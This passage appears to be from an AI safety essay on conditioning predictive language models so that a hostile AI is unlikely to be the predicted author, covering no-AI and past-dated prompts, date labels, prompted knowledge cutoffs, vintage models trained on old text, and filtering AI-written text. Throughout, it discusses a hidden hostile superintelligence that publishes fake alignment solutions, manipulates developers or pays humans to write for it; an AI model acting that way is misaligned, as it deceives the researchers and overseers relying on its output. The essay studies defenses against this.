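A user would get a better estimate from the probabilities that the model assigns to text than from asking "How likely is a nuclear war?" A predictor will answer that question with what some author would probably write. Instead, the user could supply the beginning of a statistical yearbook for 2031, stop at the line for nuclear weapons used in war, and read off the probability of a zero. This also avoids having the model write a long document that a hostile author could use to influence someone. For a complicated scenario, the user could elicit the probability of the war, then the probability that the researchers survive given the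 war, and multiply the two.

Even this method measures the event through the predictor's camera. A country in ruins may not publish a yearbook, so the existence of one is evidence against a war, and the method would underestimate the probability the model assigns to the war. Estimates this small are also hard to check. A user would need to compare thousands of the model's forecasts with what later happens to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

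The comparison also requires m, which is harder to elicit than the chance of a war because a hostile AI that hides itself would not appear in published records. A user who knows only c can rank catastrophes by likelihood, but can't tell which are likely enough to condition on safely.

### Describing a world with safer AIs

If the user can't make AI unlikely enough, they could instead use the prompt to try to ensure that any AI author is friendly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world where all the major laboratories use a safer way of building AI. Their examples include whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a human who can consult that model.

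An obvious objection is that people who know a safe method could just use it to build the AI. One answer is that a prompt can include things that are hard to get in reality, such as more cooperation between laboratories or more thorough testing. It could also include news that some technique works, without explaining how, but the effect of that news depends on the probability the predictor already assigns to the technique working.

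Suppose the predictor assigns a technique a 50% chance of working, and assigns developers a 90% chance of announcing success if it works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. An announcement of success then raises the probability that the technique works to 75%. If the predictor had assigned the technique zero chance of working, the announcement couldn't raise that probability, and would instead be evidence that the developers are mistaken or that something is manipulating them.

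Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is limited as the main defense because there is no really good idea for aligning powerful AI agents. They are more positive about using it as a backstop. A prompt about a chip shortage could mention that experts agree on a relatively safe method for building AI, in case someone builds one anyway. In the example above, if half of the AIs that people might build after the catastrophe were safe, the 1% risk from future AIs would fall to 0.5%. Mentioning the method would not reduce the risk from a hostile AI that already existed, since its makers did not use it. It would also make the prompt slightly less probable, so it could easily do more harm than good when c is already low.

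*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of AI in pretraining data changes how often base models, which have had no further training to act as assistants, choose misaligned actions. This result makes the backstop more plausible but doesn't test it, because changing the training data is a much stronger intervention than adding a few sentences to a prompt, and choosing an action on a test is different from inferring who wrote a document.

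### Asking the model which conditional to use

The user could also ask the predictor itself what to condition on, which is safer than asking for a full solution to alignment. If humans have a 1 in 20 chance of working out what to condition on and a 1 in 1,000 chance of fully solving alignment, a baseline risk of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 0.2% for the first request and 9% for the second.

But the user needs a reason to trust the answer to the first question, so they must already have a conditional that is safe enough for asking it. A hostile author could recommend a scenario that sounds cautious but to which the predictor assigns a very low probability. Asking the predictor for that probability might expose this. A recommendation whose details happen to suit a hostile AI would be harder to notice.

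Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people still need to work on the problem themselves, partly to judge whether the model is likely to find an answer. They add that this work makes the method safer, because the more progress humans make now, the more likely a predictor is to predict that humans succeed. james.lucassen and evhub list using a predictor to improve prompting strategy as an open question that they don't know how to model or evaluate.

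### The lack of tests on real models

None of these 2022 posts reports trying a no-AI conditional on a real model. Hubinger and colleagues don't either, but they propose some related experiments. In one, experimenters would tell a model to predict what a human would say, then measure how often the predicted human thinks an AI is predicting them. They would repeat this with inputs that are less and less likely to exist in the real world.

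Hubinger and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of conditioning in a small experiment that asked text-davinci-002 to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when it was dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report of snowy weather in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues weakly believe that the GPT-3.5 models they tried treat text about the future as fiction, but they say the question needs more study.

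This is weak evidence from an old model, but it points to a failure that the probability calculations leave out. If a predictor treats a report of a nuclear war in 2031 as the opening of a novel, the most likely author is a human novelist. The continuation may then be free of hostile AI influence, but the alignment research in it would be made up.

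## Restricting prompts to past or present observations

A user who doesn't trust predictions of the future can keep every date in the prompt to today or earlier. The model is still trained on text up to its training cutoff, so only the prompt restricts the date of the prediction. The user might describe an altered present, where an excellent alignment paper came out this morning, or set the prompt in 2015. Both prompts avoid the years when a hostile AI is most likely to appear.

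### The year 2050 or this morning

Prompts about the future are tempting because future research is probably better than today's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine asking a predictive model for the contents of the Alignment Forum in 2050. To answer properly, the model has to predict how the world will change between now and then, and what researchers will have written by 2050.

But any document dated 2050 in the training data was written before the cutoff. A predictor may therefore assign a higher probability to a new one being recent text with a false date than to it being a real text from 2050. On the other hand, training text comes from many years, and developers often train an existing model further on newer text. A model could learn from this that its data might one day include documents from 2050. The outcome depends on what the model has learned about its camera. If the learned camera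 stops at a fixed date, a prompt may not be able to make the model predict text from after that date.

Hubinger and colleagues tested this informally in early 2023. Besides running the newspaper test described in the last section, they found that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present, even when they told it to write from a future date. They had also believed that adding a future date to the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" produced a more serious attempt, but they dropped the example after more testing because the effect wasn't clearly real. These are anecdotes about models from 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest.

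*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better measurement. It tests whether models continue fragments such as "In 1960 there" with a past-tense verb. The year implied by a model's grammar is the first for which present or future verbs are more likely than past ones. Across 13 models with no assistant training, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

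They then told models that the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in turn. One version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, named the year correctly 94.6% of the time when asked, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Newer and larger models did better on the verbs, though not reliably. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, matched 53.3% of the years, and no other model reached 40%.

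So a prompt can change the year a model outputs while its verb tenses still fit a date near the training cutoff, which is consistent with what Hubinger and colleagues noticed about "today". But verb tense is only one sign of the date a model treats as current, and it doesn't show whether the model treats a document dated 2050 as fake.

Describing an altered present in the prompt avoids the problem of future dates, but has two drawbacks. First, a predictor asked about the present will predict only what somebody could plausibly do now, so if nobody today can do a task, it will predict a failed attempt, even when the model could succeed. Second, if the prompt specifies that the attempt succeeded, something must explain the success.

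An astonishing result can therefore look more suspicious today than in 2050. Suppose that humans have a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing a full solution to alignment today and a 1 in 5 chance of having done so by 2050. Suppose also that the chance of a hostile superintelligence existing is 1 in 10,000 today and 1 in 10 in 2050, and that it would certainly publish a fake solution. By the formula from earlier, the risk of a hostile author is 91% for a solution published today and 36% for one from 2050. For an ordinary research survey, as the last section showed, the later date is the riskier one. (All these numbers are invented.)

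Hubinger and colleagues suggest making a surprising present less surprising by removing the training data that makes it look implausible. The model might then learn to predict the filter, in which case the removal achieves nothing. They are undecided on whether predicting the present or the future is better.

### Date and source labels

A date in a document's title is weak evidence of when it was written, since anyone can type any date. Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling every training document with its date and web address. A user who wants the model to predict a real forum post from 2050 could then supply a label with that date and the forum's address. If the labels in training were always true, the model should give a label more weight than a date in the text.

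The version they favor inserts the labels at random points in the documents. This lets a user check the date and source the model predicts for a document, as well as influence that prediction. The user can stop partway through a document, add the marker that opens a label, and see which dates and sources the model assigns high probability. If a prompt is written as a document from 2050 but the model predicts a label from a fiction website in 2024, the prompt has not worked.

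The labels have to be accurate, because a model trained on some false labels will learn to rely on labels less. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training. A false label in a prompt should do less damage, as long as the model's camera covers only its training data. But if the model has learned to predict any text resembling that data, including prompts, false labels in prompts may also lead it to rely on labels less.

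Van Adrichem and colleagues ran something like a crude test of date labels, fine-tuning one copy of OLMo2-1B with the line "The current year is 2023" in front of its examples and another copy without it. The first copy named a changed year correctly 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the second. Seeing a date label in training evidently taught the model to use one. The verbs hardly improved, from 1.4% to 1.7%. However, every example had the same year, and the labels appeared only in a late stage of training. Hubinger and colleagues want each document to have its own date from the start of training, which could work much better.

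Their other idea is to train the model on text in the order people wrote it, so that it always predicts documents written after those it has already seen. The difficulty is choosing how far ahead each step should go. A continuous stream of text mostly trains the model to predict a very short time ahead, while long gaps train it to predict further ahead but provide few training examples.

Labels address the problem of fiction, but they don't make a hostile author less likely. A forum post from 2050 could be genuine and still have been written by a hostile AI. Labels may even make a hostile author more likely, as signed endorsements do, because they rule out human novelists and pranksters.

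### Prompts that contradict history

Setting a prompt in the past is supposed to lower m, the predictor's probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists. That probability should be far smaller for 2015 than for today. But a recently trained model's training data includes information about what happened in 2015 and afterwards.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt that describes a nuclear war in 2020, given to a model whose training text runs to 2022. That text includes two years of writing from a world where the war did not happen. The model might predict the aftermath of the war, which is what the user wants. It might instead continue the text as if it were fiction, or as if deceptive superintelligences had manipulated the past. Hubinger and colleagues see a fair amount of danger in using such prompts without a good understanding of what the model is doing.

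Fiction is usually the easier explanation. Suppose the chance that a human novelist wrote such a war report is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that a hostile AI planted it is 1 in 10 million. Fiction is then a thousand times more likely. Now suppose the user dislikes getting a novel and adds eyewitness accounts and technical reports until fiction is 100,000 times less likely than before. If the AI could have faked all of these, it is now a hundred times more likely than the novelist. The real war is no help, because the model already knows that it didn't happen. (These numbers are invented too.)

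A prompt that asks for a full solution to alignment published in 2015 conflicts with the model's training data. Such a paper would be famous, and the data would contain thousands of references to it, so their absence is strong evidence that the paper does not exist. Asking for a paper that does exist does not help either, because the model can at most recite it. The user can still ask for work that could have existed without leaving a trace, such as a researcher's private notebook. This is consistent with history, but it limits the user to what one person could have worked out in 2015 without anyone noticing.

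### Telling a model to forget

A user could tell the model to ignore its knowledge of history instead of trying to contradict it. People who test models as forecasters have wanted this for years, because they can't measure how well a model would have predicted an election if it already knows who won. They call such an instruction a prompted knowledge cutoff, and their experiments are the best evidence on whether a prompt can make a model predict as if it didn't know what happened later.

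In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of question on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. The instruction worked on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a fact that later changed, such as who the US president is. It worked on about 70% of questions that asked for the meaning of a word, such as "TikTok", that later gained a new one.

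The remaining questions asked about something the later event had affected, rather than about the event itself. One asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a pretended cutoff in 2018. The right answer is 2020, since nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games, but a model that uses its later knowledge will answer 2021. The success rate on such questions was only about 19.2%. This is a problem for past-dated prompts, because a research document depends on many earlier events that nobody would think to list. Gao and colleagues suggest that the low rate may be partly due to missing dates in the training text, which is a reason to label that text with dates.

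Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved on the plain instruction by making the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it, with their years. On the causal questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead halved the original rate to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. Their 50.5% starting rate is not comparable with the much lower rate in the earlier study, because they used only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, and scored them differently.

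They also named 900 historical events and asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each had ever occurred, telling it to pretend that its knowledge ended zero to nine years before the event. The model had already dated every event correctly without a cutoff. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% of the time with the two recall steps.

### Forecasts that are too good

A model may also stop mentioning what it knows but still use it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested for this by comparing pretended ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions (their data section says 470) from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The answers to 201 questions became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models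 to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models had obeyed, they would have forecast both groups about equally well.

The measure was the Brier score,

B = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

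The instruction made the models worse on the older questions, as it should, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn the outcomes thoroughly.

Asking the models to reason before answering made little difference once the cutoff instruction was in place. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, and these had larger gaps than the other six:

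| Gap in Brier score under a pretended cutoff | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Answer after written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |

Yet the reasoning models' written reasoning scored slightly better on an automated check. The check found no reference to later events in 98.8% of it, compared with 98.2% for the other models, and rated 99.4% of it logically consistent, compared with 96.7%. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches models to build respectable arguments for answers they already know. That is plausible, but three models are a small sample, and those models may just remember more.

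Sometimes the leak was obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability to a new country joining NATO in 2023 and cited the parliaments that had ratified the accession. But a Gemini model also gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, on the grounds that wars rarely end so quickly, and a forecaster with no later knowledge could have written the same thing. Readers can't tell from a single answer like this whether the model used the outcome. The advantage is visible only in scores over many questions.

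The later questions may have been harder, but human forecasters on Metaculus did only slightly worse on them, scoring 0.243 against 0.232 on the older ones. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, could not have known the answers and scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put at about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 against 0.21. This reversal is hard to explain by question difficulty, though it comes from only one pair of models.

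The results for reasoning models seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose reasoning models did far better than non-reasoning models on the causal questions. With one of the two instructions tested, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of them and DeepSeek-V3 on 15.2%. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, though nobody has tested this. Gao and colleagues offered two answers and counted a success when the model switched to the one that fitted the pretended cutoff. A model that knows what happened later can do this by working out what a person in 2018 would have said. A probability forecast doesn't come with a second answer to switch to, so the model has to estimate how uncertain it would have been.

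Li and colleagues asked for probabilities and included no document in their questions, so they did not test whom a model would identify as an author. A leaked election result therefore doesn't show that a model would attribute a paper from 2015 to an AI. Later knowledge could even help, since ten more years of history with no sign of a hostile superintelligence in 2015 would give a model more evidence that none existed then.

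Their result undermines the idea that a prompt controls which knowledge a model uses. If knowing an election's outcome still affects a model's forecast after it is told to ignore that outcome, knowing that AI systems can write research papers could still affect its prediction of who wrote one. None of these studies tested this directly by showing a model increasingly impressive documents dated 2015 and measuring how much probability it gives to a machine author.

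### Sounding like another century

Models are much better at imitating how people wrote in the past. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, a classifier usually dates GPT-6's imitations of text from 1884 to within four years of that date. But the model exaggerates whatever differs most from present-day norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. A user who wants to know what someone in 1884 would have concluded may therefore get an answer based on a present-day caricature of the period.

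Changing the year can also have too little effect. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 300 pairs of survey questions that differed only in the year. The model sometimes predicted the same answer for both years, and it was right about both less often when people's real answers had changed more.

Fine-tuning can change the era a model seems to write from without any mention of a date. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it were living in the 19th century. If fine-tuning works as an observation conditional here, the outdated names imply an author from that period. The model presumably still has its knowledge of the next hundred years, just as Maia-2 still represented the strong moves when it was predicting a weak player.

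In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) wanted people to converse with a model with no information from after 1930. They judged that a period persona would not reliably keep later knowledge out, so they instead used a model trained only on text from before that year.

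## Training only on text from before advanced AI, or with AI text removed

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date has no information about later events to exclude from its predictions. If the cutoff is 2015, for example, the training text contains no reports of later elections, wars or AI systems. However, a developer has to train the model from scratch.

Changing the data also changes the baseline probability m, which a prompt can't do directly. Suppose a model trained on today's text puts m at 1 in 10,000, and a model trained on text up to 2015 puts it at 1 in 10 million. A user asks for a document that humans have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing and that a hostile AI would certainly supply. The risk of a hostile author is then 50% with today's model and about 0.1% with the 2015 model. A sufficiently improbable request defeats the older model too. If humans have only a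 1 in 100 million chance of producing the document, its risk is 91%. (These numbers are invented.)

When a counterfactual prompt conflicts with known history, fiction or manipulation becomes a likely explanation for it. A past-only model also avoids this problem. If its training text ends in 2015, a report of a nuclear war in 2020 contradicts nothing in that text. But the report is dated after the text ends, so the model may still treat it as unlikely to be genuine.

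Ideally, m would be whatever the evidence of the period supports, but in practice it still depends mostly on how the model generalizes. Old text doesn't rule the idea out. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would come to dominate humans.

### The models that exist

Researchers built most of today's past-only models to study history, language or human behavior. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call them "vintage" language models, a phrase they credit to Owain Evans. Their model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, reports that it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, the current cutoff for US copyright. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals,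 patents and court decisions.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books that Harvard's libraries digitized. A team of economic historians trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

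*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes the smallest of these projects, which trained three models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on 6.7 billion tokens of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Training all three took six days on one rented graphics card and cost about $104.

None of these models could write a useful report on AI alignment, but they show how hard it is to build a model that doesn't know what happened after its training cutoff.

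### How later text gets into an old corpus

The date of an old document usually comes from a library catalog, which for a periodical may give only the year the series began. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's mistakes to such dates. The journal of the US House of Representatives started in 1789, so a volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed a filter set to 1913, and an early version of the model explained what the act did. Another answer included the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, which probably came from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882.

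Luo and colleagues had already removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices from the scanned books. They also built a new tokenizer from the old text, because an existing one would have contained modern words.

Before training on the Polish text, Kocur searched it for signs of later writing, including words such as "gestapo", ISBNs, and dates after 1918. Many of the matches were false positives. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and a loan issued in 1908 had repayments running to 1968. Scanning errors also turned old dates into modern ones. Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, or about 2.5% of the text, including some duplicates. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

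Even so, a check after training found 90 later documents, mostly recent translations of old books, which can easily contain none of the words on a list of modern terms. The 90 documents make up 0.04% of the text, and Kocur puts the upper limit for later text from that source at 0.38%.

AI systems used to prepare old text can also contaminate it. Yakura and colleagues report that Talkie's developers transcribed their scans with conventional character recognition because newer systems based on language models can insert present-day facts.

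The same problem comes up when developers turn a past-only model into a chatbot. They usually need thousands of example questions and answers, and a modern AI is the cheapest source. Willison reports that Talkie's examples came from reference works published before 1931. But according to Luo and colleagues, feedback from modern AI systems during this stage reintroduces modern habits. For TypewriterLM, they therefore required every word of an answer to come from the old source passage or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

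This kept modern vocabulary out of the answers, but AI still influenced the process. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a language model helped choose which answers to keep. That influence hardly matters to a historian who wants Edwardian prose, but it matters more if the purpose is to give the model no evidence that AI systems exist. Even then, a few innocuous questions are weak evidence.

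### Testing a model on its own future

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with a list of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Their measure of surprise is the number of bits per byte,

−log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes)

where the text is a description of the event and its year, and P is the probability the model gives to it. A higher number means that the model found the text harder to predict. Talkie's untuned version averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 1.24 and 1.60. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise in the early 20th century.

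A model could assign low probability to most later events and still contain information about some of them, so Luo and colleagues also asked about the events directly. They used 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could describe and date correctly, and the same Gemini model graded the answers. The lenient grade required some correct information that the question had not revealed.

| Model (chat version where there is one) | Cutoff | Recalled events before the cutoff | Recalled events after the cutoff |
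|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. When the grading also required the right year, the leak rate fell to 0.0% for Talkie and 0.1% for TypewriterLM, so some of the successes under the looser grading may be lucky guesses.

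But a model can also pass this test because it recalls little of its training text. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also recalled almost nothing from the years it was trained on. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events that its text could have covered, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. A larger model trained on the same text might reveal many more leaks. Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with scale.

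Small leaks are also more serious for this defense than for historical research, where one stray report about the New Deal barely affects a model's picture of 1913. A detailed account of a modern chatbot could raise a baseline probability of 1 in 10 million by a large factor if the model treats it as true. None of these tests measured knowledge of AI specifically.

Kocur compared how well models predict 14 old and 14 new terms in sentences written in period style. The largest Polish model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for the terms from after 1918. Bielik-1.5B, a modern Polish model, predicted the later terms very slightly better than the older ones. The gap also appeared for words such as "radar" and "helicopter", which Kocur had not used to filter the text, so it doesn't just reflect the filter list.

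The Polish model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently confusing the EU with a dynastic union. A past-only model may similarly misinterpret a request about modern AI and write fluently about something else. The user would have to explain the problem using concepts from the model's training data, and a good enough explanation would also reveal that advanced AI is possible.

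### Talkie against prompted modern models

*Chronologic* compares past-only models with modern models that receive a description of the period and writer to imitate. It has 866 questions about English writing from 1831 to 1930, with correct answers drawn from texts of the time. Some ask for a missing sentence, others for a line a certain character might speak or for a fact in a period encyclopedia.

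One way of scoring a model is to measure the probability it gives to the real answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's untuned version came first in every category:

| Picks the real answer as most probable | Talkie | Talkie's counterpart trained on web text | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% | 10.8% |
| Writing in a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% | 8.8% |
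| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% | 38.0% |

Talkie and its web-trained counterpart are the same size, which is good evidence that the old text caused the gap between them. Part of the gap only reflects style, because a modern model can assign a low probability to a correct answer that is worded in an old-fashioned way. Talkie's overall Brier score was also only slightly better than Qwen's (0.157 against 0.161).

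When the models wrote their own answers, the best modern ones won easily. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all at filling in missing text and at matching the requested date, and close to the highest on writing in context and on knowledge:

| Score out of 100 for written answers | Talkie (chat version) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 6.3 | 93.0 |
| Writing in a given context | 32.9 | 71.4 |
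| Knowledge and inference | 22.6 | 96.1 |
| Style fits the requested date | 87.7 | 99.3 |
| Reads like human writing | 32.1 | 23.7 |

Talkie's answers also sounded about 13 years too recent on average, compared with 4 for GPT-6 Astra. A model trained only on text from before 1930 can still have trouble distinguishing 1850 from 1920. Talkie did better only at sounding human, and *Chronologic* advises giving that score little weight.

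These written answers come from a 13-billion-parameter model and some of the strongest commercial systems, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to training on old text. GPT-6 Astra is missing from the probability test, which requires access to a model's token probabilities.

*Chronologic* suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect carefully on the past, not from models trained without information about the present. That may well be right for chatbots, but a defense against hostile authors requires a model that lacks this information. GPT-6 Astra can write an excellent letter in the style of 1884 even though it has information about AI systems writing letters. The probability test is closer to what this defense needs, since it measures what text a model predicts for a given period.

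### What the old text costs

Luo and colleagues also gave the models standard multiple-choice tests of school science and everyday common sense. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
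| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but is only slightly better on common sense. Qwen3-4B does much better than both historical models, though it is smaller than either.

Unfamiliar language explains part of this. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet rewrite 2,048 of the common-sense questions for an earlier century, so that someone baking cookies might instead bake biscuits at the hearth. Talkie scored 52.3% on these and Qwen3-4B scored 54.0%, so Qwen's lead shrank from 16 points on the original test to less than two. That is encouraging for past-only models, but choosing the likeliest ending to an everyday scene is very different from doing research.

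The supply of old text is a harder limit. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 training tokens for each parameter, and Talkie's 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters match it exactly. A much larger model would have to train on the same text repeatedly. In Kocur's experiments, a second pass over the Polish text improved predictions about half as much as moving to a model two or three times the size. Enlarging the model can therefore still help, at least at this tiny scale, but developers can only get more text from 1913 by scanning more of it.

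Much of the scanned text is also damaged. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and could not repair nine of them, often because the scanner had mixed lines from neighboring columns.

### A cutoff in 2019

A developer who wants to avoid AI authors could use a cutoff at the end of 2019 instead of 1930. This would exclude GPT-3 and everything after it, while keeping decades of digital text, modern science and most of the software people still use. Archives of old web crawls hold far more text than the scanned books used to train Talkie. They are also better evidence of dates than a library catalog, since a copy of a web page saved in 2019 cannot contain a sentence added in 2023.

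Luo and colleagues describe existing families of small models with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. Researchers built them mainly to test financial forecasts without the outcomes appearing in the training data. Each model was trained on around 100 billion tokens, and the largest have 4 billion parameters. These models show that recent cutoffs are practical, but they are too small to tell us how much worse a 2019 cutoff would make a frontier model.

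Ending the training data in 2019 would probably weaken a model only moderately overall, because it could still learn grammar, arithmetic and how to follow an argument from older text. The loss would be greatest in fast-moving fields such as AI alignment. The model would have read nothing about how today's language models behave, or about most of the methods researchers have tried on them.

The user could put the missing papers into the prompt, but this undoes much of the benefit. From 2026 papers about AI agents, the model can infer that such agents exist. It then has to estimate the chance of a hostile one from that evidence instead of from the evidence of 2019. Summaries that omit the systems' abilities might help a little, but they would also omit much of what the research is about.

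Text from 2019 also contains plenty of writing about hostile superintelligence, including the paperclip story, but little evidence that such an AI already existed. The model's baseline should therefore be low for documents dated 2019. It would be higher for documents dated 2026, because the model would have to forecast seven years of AI progress.

A fixed cutoff also gets worse with time. In 2035, a model trained on text up to 2019 would be missing 16 years of human work, and someone would need to have kept a clean copy of the old text. Moving the cutoff forward adds the missing work, but also more AI text and more evidence about powerful AI. A 2019 cutoff therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for problems people already understood in 2019, but a poor one for problems that modern AI created.

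### Removing what AI systems wrote

A developer could instead keep the recent text and delete only the documents that AI systems wrote. The model would train on thousands of news stories about chatbots but on nothing written by one. It might then learn that its data only ever includes human writing, and predict a human author even for a document from 2026. It would keep nearly all of the useful knowledge that a model trained only on older text loses.

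Removing AI text requires a reliable way to tell it from human text. For *Chronologic*, researchers trained a classifier to separate real historical passages from imitations by language models. It was right 88% of the time on passages left out of its training, and 90% of the time in a test on models left out of its training. The passages were short and the imitations were of old prose, so a classifier for modern web pages could be more or less accurate.

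Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents, 200 of them written by AI, and a classifier that correctly labels 90% of each kind. Filtering removes 180 AI documents and 80 human ones. AI wrote 20 of the remaining 740 documents, or 2.7%. Because these remain in the training data, the model can't learn that AI text never appears. A stricter filter would leave fewer AI documents but delete more human ones.

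The same errors affect estimates of how much of the web is now AI-written. With this classifier, a collection of purely human pages would appear to be 10% AI-written. If it missed half of the text written by newer models, a web half-written by those models would appear to be 30% AI-written. The accuracy of any such estimate depends on the classifier's error rates on the models people are using, and those rates change with every release.

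Filters also remove clumsy AI text most easily and leave the AI text that most resembles human writing. On *Chronologic*'s 100-point scale for sounding human, ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 11.9 and a fine-tuned copy scored 88.4. A hostile AI that wanted its text to be read would presumably make it sound human.

Even if a filter removes all AI text, the model may not learn that the text it predicts is never written by an AI. It could instead learn that the text never has the verbal habits typical of present-day chatbots, which fits the training data equally well. In that case, the model would still treat a superintelligence that writes like a careful human as a possible author. Nobody understands how models learn about their own data collection well enough to say which rule they would learn.

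The most serious objection is that a hostile AI could persuade or pay a person to write what it wants, and the document would then pass any test for human authorship. Deleting AI text lowers s in the formula, the chance that a hostile AI would bring about the observations in the prompt, because the AI has to go through a human, but it doesn't lower m. An AI able to take over the world should easily find a willing human writer, so s may fall very little.

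The filter is more promising against ordinary AI authors. A model trained on unfiltered text from 2026 can reasonably attribute a competent, bland article to a chatbot, even when the request is not improbable. Removing most chatbot text should make this less common, even if it does little about a superintelligence.

### Adding or removing text about AI

What humans write about AI also affects a model, and this has been tested directly. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AIs raised it. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

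If the effect carries over to imagined authors, training on added stories about trustworthy AIs could serve the same purpose as the safer-AI backstop in a prompt. The model might still attribute a brilliant report to a machine, but to a less hostile one. This would be more useful than a lower rate of bad choices on a test, but it is less certain. A capable predictor could detect that the added stories are much more cheerful than the rest of its evidence, and treat them as evidence about its training data rather than about AI.

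Removing every discussion of AI would go further, and might leave a model with little idea that a hostile superintelligence is possible. It would also remove all the literature on alignment, so a developer could do this for a model meant to work on chemistry or medicine, but not for one meant to write about how to make AI safe.

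## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the answers nobody reads

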